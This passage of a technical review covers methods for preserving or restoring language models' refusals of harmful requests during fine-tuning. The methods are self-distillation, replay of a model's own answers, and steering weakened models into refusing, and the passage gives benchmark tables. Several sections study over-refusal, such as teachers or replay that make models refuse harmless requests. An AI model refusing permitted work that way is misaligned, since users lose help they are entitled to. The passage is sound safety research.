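The student can also learn phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as an opening "Based on the text...". Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss suppresses these phrases. This fix might protect refusals by accident, since safety training acts mostly on an answer's opening tokens. Tests of the method's effect on refusals should therefore include runs with and without the fix.

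Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)* independently reran the original code and found a smaller advantage for self-distillation. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four variants scored between 67.0% and 69.1% on tool use, compared with 66.0% for SFT. These scores are all multiples of 1/97, which suggests that the test had 97 questions and that the variants answered one to three more correctly than SFT. On chemistry, which these models had not trained on, SFT scored 36.9% and the four variants scored between 33.3% and 36.7%. In this setup, at one learning rate, SFT caused no more forgetting than self-distillation.

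The advantage was clearer when Thinking Machines used its own implementation to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on tool use. SFT lowered the model's chemistry score by 9 to 17 points, depending on the learning rate, while self-distillation changed it by −1 to +7 points. Thinking Machines then trained the models on chemistry. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, the SFT model kept all of its tool-use score and the self-distilled model kept 94%. At $10^{-3}$, the SFT model kept 12% and the self-distilled model kept 52%. Self-distillation reduced the harm from a badly chosen learning rate, but the choice still mattered.

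Researchers also disagree about whether to use a moving-average teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a frozen teacher gave stable training but worse results, because it didn't incorporate the student's progress. Thinking Machines found no clear difference between frozen and moving-average teachers. Researchers agree more that the current student should not be its own teacher, since small random changes feed back into the training target and grow. In one comparison on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a student scored 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% when it was its own constantly updated teacher. Recursive self-distillation, in which each updated model becomes the next teacher, deliberately creates a slower version of this feedback loop.

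### Thinking models lose their second thoughts

Thinking models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) trained five of them, from the Qwen3 and OLMo families, on maths problems. Each model's teacher was a copy of the starting model that also saw the full solution. Average accuracy on three maths competitions fell in all five models, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

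Further runs with the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, point to the solution as the source of the trouble.

| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Teacher sees the solution? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student | Yes | 30.8% |

On-policy distillation from the larger model helped only when that teacher wasn't given the solution. All the trained models were limited to answers of 4,096 tokens in training and 38,912 in the tests, so this mismatch can't be the only reason distillation didn't help when the teacher had the solution.

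Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher that has the solution doesn't need to reconsider. Words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" often mark the points where a thinking model checks its work or changes course, and the informed teacher gives them very low probabilities. In one answer that ended correctly, it gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. After training with the informed Qwen3-8B teacher, the student used "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. With the uninformed version of that teacher, the rate was 3.8. The researchers stress that this pattern doesn't prove that less reconsidering caused the drop in accuracy.

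Shenfeld and colleagues reported the opposite result for a thinking model. Their method raised OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy on clinical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT lowered it to 23.5%. The two findings are compatible because the clinical demonstrations contained no chain of reasoning, and Kaur and colleagues found much milder damage when the teacher saw only the final answer. The clinical answers also averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas the maths losses appeared mainly when models were allowed much longer answers.

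Neither group tested refusals, but the maths result still raises a safety concern. A thinking model may begin to comply with a harmful request and then switch to refusing partway through its reasoning. Training that discourages self-correction could make this switch less common.

### Training a safety prompt into the weights

The extra information in the teacher's prompt can be a system prompt (the standing instructions that steer a chat model) instead of a worked answer. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen teacher a system prompt and trained the student to behave as if it had the same prompt. They compared this with the older approach of training on the teacher's text.

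They distilled one of their prompts, which was about safety, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into the 3-billion-parameter version and tested the students on unrelated medical questions. The on-policy student roughly kept its original medical accuracy and scored about 4 points higher than the student trained on the teacher's text.

This result measures how much medical skill survives safety training, so it doesn't show whether training on medicine erodes safety. The safety task also required the models to judge whether statements such as tweets broke safety standards, not to refuse requests. A model can become better at spotting hate speech without becoming any less willing to write it.

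*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which safety training weakens reasoning. It compares three sources of supervision across five model configurations: text from an external teacher, saved text from the model itself, and token-by-token scores that a safety-prompted copy of the model gives to the model's fresh samples. The balance between safety and reasoning improved from the first source to the second, and again from the second to the third. The model wrote the text in both the second and third cases, so self-authorship alone doesn't explain the last improvement. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of fresh samples from that of token-by-token scoring.

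A student can also learn from a teacher that refuses far too often without copying all of its faults. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refuses nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the distilled students show no such over-refusal. These instructions are everyday requests, so harmless questions that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, would be a harder test.

### Safety that survives a later fine-tune

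In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation during safety training, then applied ordinary SFT on GSM8K's reference solutions. They counted harmful answers before and after this harmless fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows whether distillation can prepare a model for later SFT, not whether fine-tuning on the model's own samples protects its refusals.

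The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a small model with safety built into its pretraining, the initial training on raw text. Its developers had rewritten risky web pages as safer text, refusal dialogues and educational articles. Models trained this way keep their refusals unusually well, but pretraining is expensive and SafeLM-1.7B is weak at general tasks. Shang and colleagues wanted to transfer its robustness to more capable models.

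The students began as ordinary pretrained models. They wrote responses to prompts from the safety-pretraining data, and the teacher scored each token. This distillation term made up 70% of the loss, and ordinary SFT on general and safety instructions made up the rest. The team then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K for one epoch. The table shows each model's general ability before the GSM8K training and the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully, averaged over four benchmarks.

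| 1.7-billion-parameter model | Harmful answers before GSM8K | Harmful answers after GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary model, standard safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary model, on-policy distillation from a teacher with standard safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary model, trained on the safety-pretrained teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
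| Ordinary model, on-policy distillation from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

On-policy distillation from the safety-pretrained teacher cut the rise in harmful answers after maths training from 11.6 points to 5.0. The student trained on that teacher's text looked almost as safe before the maths training but ended up slightly worse than the model with standard safety training. Testing a newly trained model's safety is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave after fine-tuning.

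The result fits the idea of shallow safety alignment. In on-policy distillation, the student writes partly harmful responses, which ordinary safety examples lack, and the teacher corrects them. Early in training, one student answered a request for tools that collect email addresses by apologising and then offering information about popular tools. Later, it refused without naming any. On-policy distillation also reduced the probability of harmful words in harmful continuations far more than training on the teacher's text did.

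The cause remains somewhat uncertain. The two kinds of distillation used opposite directions of KL as well as text from different sources. The general-ability scores come from before the GSM8K training, so they don't show whether the distilled student learned as much maths as the others. If it learned less, that could explain part of its safety.

The benefit was smaller for larger students from another family. Compared with standard safety training, distillation prevented 57% of the rise in harmful answers for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, 46% for Llama-3.2-3B and 29% for Llama-3-8B. On JailbreakBench, one of the four benchmarks, the distilled 8B model did slightly worse after fine-tuning than the one with standard safety training (18% against 15%). The Llama models split text into different tokens from the teacher's, so the team had to align the two vocabularies first. A cruder alignment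 left the 3B student less safe after fine-tuning than standard safety training did. The study used only one safety-pretrained teacher, so it isn't clear whether a larger teacher would work better for large students.

The protection also weakened when the fine-tuning data contained harmful examples. On a separate set of harmful questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter student gave harmful answers 21.4% of the time after training on GSM8K alone, compared with 38.4% for the model with standard safety training. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%. At a fifth or more, the two models were about equally harmful. The safety-pretrained model still gave harmful answers only 23.2% of the time when a fifth of the data was harmful.

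## Replaying the model's own responses during fine-tuning

Methods that train only on the new task's prompts can protect refusals only indirectly. Self-replay also trains on the model's own earlier answers to other prompts. If some of those prompts are harmful, the loss acts directly on whether the model refuses or complies.

### The replay loss

With $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, the mixed loss is

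$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{task}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{replay}},\;y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of replay. In practice, engineers often just shuffle the replay examples into the task data. If replay makes up a share $r$ of the mixture, then $\lambda = r/(1-r)$, as Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, point out. A 10% share gives $\lambda = 1/9$.

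Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that the second term is a KL penalty. For a single replay prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big) + H\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The last term is the entropy of the starting model's answers, which training can't change. On average, replay therefore penalises movement away from the starting model, but only on the replay prompts. Engineers can include harmful requests among those prompts.

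Single sampled tokens give a noisy estimate of the penalty. A more precise version compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token.

The penalty preserves the starting model's faults as well as its refusals. Suppose the starting model refuses a certain harmful request half the time, and treat refusing as a single choice. If fine-tuning lowers that rate to 30%, replaying the starting model's answers raises the score for refusing by 0.20 units on average, and the score stops rising once the rate is back at 50%. If an engineer supplies a refusal as the training answer instead, the score rises by 0.70 units and keeps rising until the model always refuses.

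### General self-replay

In general self-replay, the model writes both the prompts and the answers. Replaying generated examples predates chat models, and Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to these models in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*. They trained models on several tasks in turn and used the following method before each new task.

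1. The original model sees two examples of an earlier task and writes new ones like them. The team doesn't use the latest version for this step because fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.
2. The latest version of the model replaces the answers with its own.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the results into 20 groups and picks the examples nearest the centre of each.
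4. The selected examples join the training data for the next task.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on five tasks, one after another, including question answering, summarisation and translation. Its average score, measured by word overlap with reference answers, was 32.3 without replay and 52.6 when it replayed examples it had written itself. Replaying stored real examples gave 50.2 to 50.9, and training on all five tasks at once gave 52.8. The method needs 1% of the real data for its demonstrations, and its replay prompts imitate the earlier tasks. Retention was tested on those tasks, AlpacaEval and MMLU, none of which measures refusal of harmful requests.

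Marek and colleagues used no demonstrations. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the beginning-of-text token, and it wrote text resembling its pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, a passage on the history of Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Standard fine-tuning lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Adding a KL penalty on the self-written text almost completely prevented this drop.

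The same KL penalty worked equally well on text from OLMo 3's pretraining data, which the Llama model had not written. But ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. So who wrote the text mattered when the model was trained to predict its tokens, but not when it was trained to match the starting model's probabilities. The KL penalty uses the text only as context for comparing the fine-tuned model's predictions with the starting model's.

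Replay can't prevent all forgetting if a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Most of their experiments used models of this scale, so it is uncertain how soon a large chat model would reach this limit.

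There appears to be no published test of whether general self-replay, without harmful prompts, preserves refusals. The three benchmarks in the Verilog experiment measure knowledge, and its replay text consists of documents, not conversations, so it contains no user request for the model to refuse. The nearest evidence comes from Fraser and colleagues, who trained a small Llama model on its own Dolly answers, but they did not also train it on another task that would change its starting behaviour. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes a method meant to reconstruct data resembling a model's original alignment data, which might include some harmful prompts by chance.

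### Replaying refusals

Fang and colleagues include harmful prompts on purpose. In their method, GR-SAP, the starting model writes safety-related requests and then answers them. Filters remove requests that are garbled, repetitive or off-topic. A classifier flags unsafe answers, and the pipeline rewrites them to be safe. The resulting examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

The team trained four models on five tasks, including GSM8K and medical exam questions. The table gives the percentage of answers to safety prompts that a classifier judged harmful, averaged over the five tasks. Every replay column uses the same 10% share. Of the four models, only OLMo 2 has published training data, so the team could replay the original safety examples only for that model.

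| Model | No replay | Aegis (public safety data) | BeaverTails (public safety data) | Original safety data | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | – | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | – | 10.70 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | – | 13.68 |

Fang and colleagues blame low-quality examples for the poor results with BeaverTails, so those results don't show much about who should write the answers. Aegis is a fairer comparison, and GR-SAP did better than Aegis on three models and slightly worse on Mistral. On OLMo 2, self-written data did about as well as the original safety data, but there was little harm to prevent.

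Most of the gain on Llama 3 came from revising the model's own answers. Replaying its unedited requests and answers reduced harmful responses only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Filtering the requests and dropping the unsafe answers reduced the rate to 4.99%, and revising those answers instead reduced it to 0.58%. This roughly fits the KL reading, which predicts that replaying a model's own behaviour should not reduce the harmful response rate below its starting level. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 already gave harmful answers to 10.5% of the requests in WildJailbreak, one of the four test sets.

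The team also raised the share of revised examples to about half of the replay data when there were enough of them, although unsafe answers typically made up less than a tenth of the generated set. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of the revisions from the effect of giving difficult requests more weight. On OLMo 2, which began with far fewer unsafe answers, unedited replay gave a rate of 0.55%, nearly as good as the full method.

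Adding more replay data sometimes made safety worse. After GSM8K training, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% with a 10% replay share to 8.07% as the share approached 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data blurs the model's safety boundaries. Another possibility is that revised examples ran short, so larger mixtures contained a higher proportion of the easy examples.

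Task accuracy mostly stayed within a point of plain fine-tuning, but Mistral's accuracy fell by about nine points on WinoGrande and four on the medical questions. The study reports only harmful answers and task accuracy, so some of the safety gains may come with more over-refusal.

### The same prompts with two kinds of target

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) kept the replay examples fixed and changed what the model learned from them. The examples were 500 prompts with answers from WildJailbreak. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, with helpful answers. They mixed these with 5,000 examples of each new task. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct first to complete code, then to summarise German news, and then to answer science questions.

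In one condition, the models trained on the supplied answers with the ordinary SFT loss. Another used only a penalty on the squared difference between their scores for each possible next token and the starting model's, along the same supplied text. A further condition used both the loss and the penalty. The penalty isn't exactly a KL divergence, but it is also meant to keep the model close to its starting point.

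The table's first column of figures shows the percentage of 240 harmful requests that led to a harmful answer. The other two show over-refusal on XSTest and on OR-Bench-Hard, a harder set of the same kind. All results after training are averages over three task orders.

| Model and replay target | Harmful answers | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
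| Mistral, no replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistral, supplied answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Mistral, starting model's scores | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Mistral, both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama, before training | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama, supplied answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama, starting model's scores | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama, both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

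Matching the starting model prevented safety erosion in both models, but it left Mistral answering nearly half of the harmful requests. Supplied refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but made both models much more likely to refuse harmless XSTest requests. Matching the starting model can also preserve unwanted refusals. Llama refused 72.4% of OR-Bench-Hard requests before training, 11.1% after fine-tuning without replay, and 74.9% after fine-tuning that matched the starting model.

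The better target therefore depends on the starting model. If the model already refuses well, like Llama, matching its own behaviour restores nearly all of the lost safety with little extra over-refusal, but this isn't enough for Mistral.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful requests that the starting model had refused, so bad examples in the replay set don't explain the difference on Mistral. Training on supplied refusals must have changed its behaviour on other requests too. Both conditions used the same text, none of it written by Mistral, so the experiment compares training targets, not authorship. It doesn't show whether ordinary SFT on Mistral's own written refusals would have effects closer to those of matching its scores or those of training on supplied refusals.

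A model trained on supplied refusals may even learn to refuse through a different internal mechanism. Earlier research found that refusal often depends on one direction in a model's internal activity, and removing this direction stops most refusals. In Llama, removing it cut refusals by 71% after training to match the starting model, but by only 6% after training on supplied refusals.

A separate safety model can also provide the probabilities, which avoids copying the starting model's faults. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) train such a model, the teacher, on refusals and helpful answers. They then train a model without safety training on the user's task, using a KL penalty to keep its probabilities close to the teacher's on safety prompts.

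Their preliminary results also support adding safety data during fine-tuning rather than before it. With 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 maths examples, the harmful score was 4.9 when safety training came first and 0.9 when the two were mixed. Mixing also raised task accuracy from 42.8% to 47.6%, even though the safety and task gradients conflicted about ten times as often.

### How many examples, and which

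A small amount of replay can be useful. Pham and colleagues added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Their work shows what kinds of examples are worth generating, although it wasn't self-replay because another language model had written the safety answers.

The team first compared four kinds of example, 50 at a time: refusals of harmful requests, safe but compliant answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. The team then chose refusals evenly across categories of harm and compared them with a random sample of the safety data.

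On a harm scale from 0 to 4, the model scored 2.37 with no safety examples. Adding 150 random examples lowered the score to 1.48, while adding 150 selected ones lowered it to 1.19. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.57 for random and 0.53 for selected, so selection mattered much less when there was plenty of data. In the results, harm fell by about 41% with 100 added examples, which is 0.5% of the Alpaca set. The abstract reports the same reduction but gives the amount of added data as 0.05%.

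These figures broadly match an estimate in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), based on a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, that a model will often answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely if refusals make up about 5% of its training data. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, disguised harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time with 1,000 random examples, equal to 5% of the Alpaca set. But Pham and colleagues don't identify their Llama 2 model as the chat version. If they used the version without safety training, they measured how many examples it takes to teach refusal, and preserving refusal might take fewer.

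### Why replay causes over-refusal

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the over-refusal that Pham and colleagues saw with too many safety examples. Harmful requests contain harmless wording as well as harmful content, and training on refusals teaches the model to associate both with refusing. For example, if many replay prompts ask for "a step-by-step guide", the model may start to refuse harmless requests for step-by-step guides.

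The obvious remedy for over-refusal is to replay helpful answers to harmless requests that sound harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's buffer already included such answers, as 30% of the total. On Mistral, they also tested a 50% share, under the combined target and with two of the task orders. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points, but harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points, and the model still refused about half of the benchmark's harmless requests.

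A model can write its own helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), the model answers each prompt four times, a classifier flags the refusals, and one of the remaining answers becomes the training target. The study's 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and the procedure kept 91% of the prompts.

If the model refused at random, four attempts would almost always include a helpful answer, and the method would keep more than 99% of the prompts. The lower figure means that the model refuses some harmless prompts nearly every time. The method drops those prompts, even though over-refusal is worst on them and a good example would help most there. To include them, an engineer would need an answer from another source or a prompt that gets the model to answer.

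### Stock refusals as outliers

The wording of refusals may affect how long the refusal behavior lasts during fine-tuning. Chat models often decline in stock phrases. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of its replies began "I cannot provide information". Among replies to harmless instructions, the most common opening appeared only about 1% of the time.

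They argue that stock refusals are outliers in two senses: a pretrained model assigns them low probability, and they hardly vary with the request. Such text is easy to learn. Models learned a fixed refusal in about 100 training steps, and an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly. For a pretrained Llama-3-8B, the gradient from a fixed refusal was about eight times as large as that from a safe answer written for the particular request. The researchers expected text learned this way to be easy to overwrite too.

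To test this, they trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful instructions had one of three kinds of answer: fixed refusals, the ordinary replies of each model's instruction-tuned version, or explanatory refusals. To get the explanatory refusals, they made two of the three instruction-tuned versions less likely to refuse, then told all three to "analyze how and why this instruction is harmful". They then fine-tuned all the trained models on 10,000 Alpaca examples with no safety data.

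Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench before and after training on Alpaca. The figure in brackets is the number of safe answers after training as a share of the number before.

| Pretrained model | Fixed refusals | Instruction-tuned model's replies | Explanatory refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 (50%) | 46.5 → 63.8 (68%) | 28.8 → 58.7 (58%) |
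| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 (18%) | 18.3 → 73.2 (33%) | 10.5 → 70.1 (33%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 (35%) | 37.7 → 68.7 (50%) | 35.1 → 60.6 (61%) |

Explanatory refusals gave the lowest rate of harmful answers at both stages and persisted better than fixed refusals in every case. They also persisted better when the later training used GSM8K. Llama's refusal rate then fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with explanatory refusals and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed ones. Over-refusal on XSTest was about the same, at 9.6% and 9.2%.

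Zhang and colleagues overstate their case, though, when they present explanatory refusals as consistently better retained. Explanatory refusals kept a larger share of safe answers than the instruction-tuned model's ordinary replies on Llama, the same share on Mistral and a smaller share on Qwen. Much of their safety advantage on Qwen existed before the Alpaca training. Length could also explain some of the results. The explanatory answers for Llama averaged 117 words, so 1,000 of them contain far more safety text than 1,000 one-line refusals.

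The researchers also warn that a model's own answers aren't necessarily natural. A safety-trained model often refuses in stock phrases, and self-replay puts those phrases back into the training data. The phrases are outliers for the pretrained model, but the safety-trained model already gives them high probability. Replaying them therefore changes the model little, and the replay examples can keep correcting any drift during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used no safety data in the later training, so their results don't show whether explanatory refusals are still better when the model replays them alongside the new task.

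## Restoring refusals that fine-tuning has already weakened

Replay protects refusals only if the engineer sets it up before fine-tuning. Restoring refusals afterwards is harder because the model's own answers now often comply with harmful requests. Suppose a model once refused a request for malware 99% of the time and now refuses 20% of the time. Training it on its own unfiltered answers would, on average, leave the rate at 20%. Raising the rate requires a separate signal that the compliant answers are wrong. Researchers have taken this signal from an earlier checkpoint of the model, or from the weakened model itself when instructed to refuse.

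### An earlier checkpoint as teacher

In October 2025, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* described a similar repair for instruction-following. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on mixtures of documents and chat data. The chat data was a form of self-replay, in which Qwen3-8B answered prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chat and instruction-following data. These answers preserved chat skills better than those from the larger Qwen3-32B, but no mixture kept the original score. With LoRA, the model also lost some instruction-following ability and learned less from the documents.

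Thinking Machines then ran on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The fine-tuned model answered Tulu 3 prompts, and each token $y_t$ that it wrote received the score

$$\log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the weakened model opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 80% of the time and the original model did so 2% of the time, the token's score would be ln(0.02/0.80), or about −3.7, and training would make the token less likely.

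| Model | Questions about company documents | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70–30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost in instruction-following, and the document score also rose. But the table has no repair result for the model that had fallen to 45%, so the experiment shows recovery only from mild damage.

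The post reports no test of refusal. Like instruction-following, refusal comes largely from post-training, so the original model could plausibly restore it in the same way. Thinking Machines chose its prompts to recover instruction-following, however, and restoring refusal would require prompts that include harmful requests, as it does with replay. The original model would also pass on its own mistakes.

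Training on saved answers from the original model would take less compute, but it is less reliable. When Thinking Machines ran supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B with the model's own samples, instruction-following declined at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that small random changes from individual batches add up, whereas a fixed teacher that scores fresh samples keeps correcting the model.

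### Steering the weakened model into refusing

A team that downloads a weakened model may have no safer checkpoint to take safe answers from. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) take them from the weakened model itself. They work with reasoning models and build the training set once, before fine-tuning.

1. Take harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain, a public safety dataset for reasoning models.
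2. Put an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
3. Sample one response to each prompt, including the reasoning, from a frozen copy of the model. Harmless prompts get no added instruction.
4. Discard every response that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, judges unsafe.
5. Delete the instruction and run ordinary SFT on the original prompts with the remaining responses.

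The method assumes that the model can still recognise harm but no longer acts on it, much as *DataShield* found after benign fine-tuning. The filter's rejection rates support this assumption. With the instruction in place, Llama Guard rejected only 4.8% of Qwen3-0.6B's responses to harmful prompts and 0.2% of Qwen3-8B's, but 12.9% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's.

The team trained the models with LoRA for three epochs. In the table, "harmful answers" is the average rate on StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and HarmBench (another set of harmful requests). XSTest measures over-refusal, and reasoning is average accuracy on three maths benchmarks and a set of graduate-level science questions. Each cell gives the percentages before and after training.

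| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6 → 37.4 | 5.2 → 6.4 | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 → 22.5 | 1.2 → 2.0 | 64.9 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 2.8 | 74.5 → 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 → 5.6 | 0.4 → 1.2 | 76.1 → 78.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.8 → 6.0 | 1.6 → 4.4 | 82.7 → 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.0 → 55.9 | 0.0 → 1.2 | 53.8 → 57.3 |
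| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 → 39.2 | 1.2 → 0.4 | 69.2 → 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 → 24.9 | 0.4 → 1.6 | 67.7 → 67.6 |

Harmful answers fell in every model with almost no loss in reasoning performance, but the smaller models remained unsafe. Lee and colleagues attribute the weak refusals to reasoning-oriented training, although they started from released models and didn't measure earlier versions. The results show that the method adds refusals, but not how much of an earlier level it restores or whether it works on a chat model weakened by, say, maths SFT.

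Llama Guard both filtered the training data and judged the harmful answers, so the models could have learned just to satisfy that classifier. Filtering with WildGuard instead gave almost the same scores, which makes this less likely. The wording of the instruction mattered more than the choice of filter, and asking Qwen3-0.6B to assess the risk or examine the intent before refusing gave clearly worse safety. Placing the instruction after the prompt worked about as well.

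The reasoning in the refusals usually helped too. Removing it and keeping only the final refusal lowered Qwen3-4B's reasoning score to 57.8% and made most models less safe. Qwen3-0.6B, however, scored slightly better on safety without the reasoning.

### What the instruction adds to the filter

Lee and colleagues tested whether filtering could find safe answers without steering. They sampled five ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. On Qwen3-8B, their safety average, which combines harmful answers and over-refusal (lower is better), rose from 19.6 to 21.3. With steering, it fell to 4.5.

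Requiring all five answers to be safe was an unusually harsh filter. A prompt that the model answers safely 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing, and one that it answers safely 20% of the time has a 0.03% chance. The training set therefore contained mostly prompts that the model already answered safely. Keeping a prompt if any of the five answers was safe would retain 67% of prompts even at the 20% level. The experiment shows that the stricter rule fails, but a looser filter might need much less steering.

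Lee and colleagues justify self-generated data with the same KL formula that *RL's Razor* uses for correct answers, replacing "correct" with "safe". Under this formula, the closest always-safe policy is the current model conditioned on being safe. Steering moves the target away from that policy because it changes which safe answers the model gives, as well as how often it answers safely.

Suppose the unsteered model complies with a harmful request 70% of the time, redirects the user to something harmless 20% of the time and refuses flatly 10% of the time. The filter then accepts two redirections for every flat refusal. Under the instruction, the model complies 2% of the time, redirects 8% and refuses flatly 90%. The filter passes 98% of these answers instead of 30%, but 92% of the accepted answers are flat refusals. Conditioning on safety alone gives a KL divergence of 1.20 nats from the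 unsteered model, and the change in the kind of safe answer adds 0.76.

The paper proves that steering still moves the target less than an external teacher does if this extra shift is smaller than the teacher's mismatch. It doesn't measure either quantity, but it reports as indirect evidence that ThinkSafe's safety data had a perplexity of 1.55 under Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples that a larger model wrote guided by a safety policy. In any case, staying close to a weakened model helps preserve its skills, while the safety comes from the instruction and the filter.

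### Cost compared with online training

Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B with two methods that sample new answers throughout training. GRPO rewarded answers according to Llama Guard's confidence that they were safe. On-policy self-distillation used a frozen copy of the model as the teacher and gave it the refusal instruction on harmful prompts. They also tested a variant of ThinkSafe that kept the saved answers but, on harmless prompts, trained the model to match the frozen copy's full next-token probabilities. All runs used two Nvidia H100 GPUs.

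| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with full probabilities on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |

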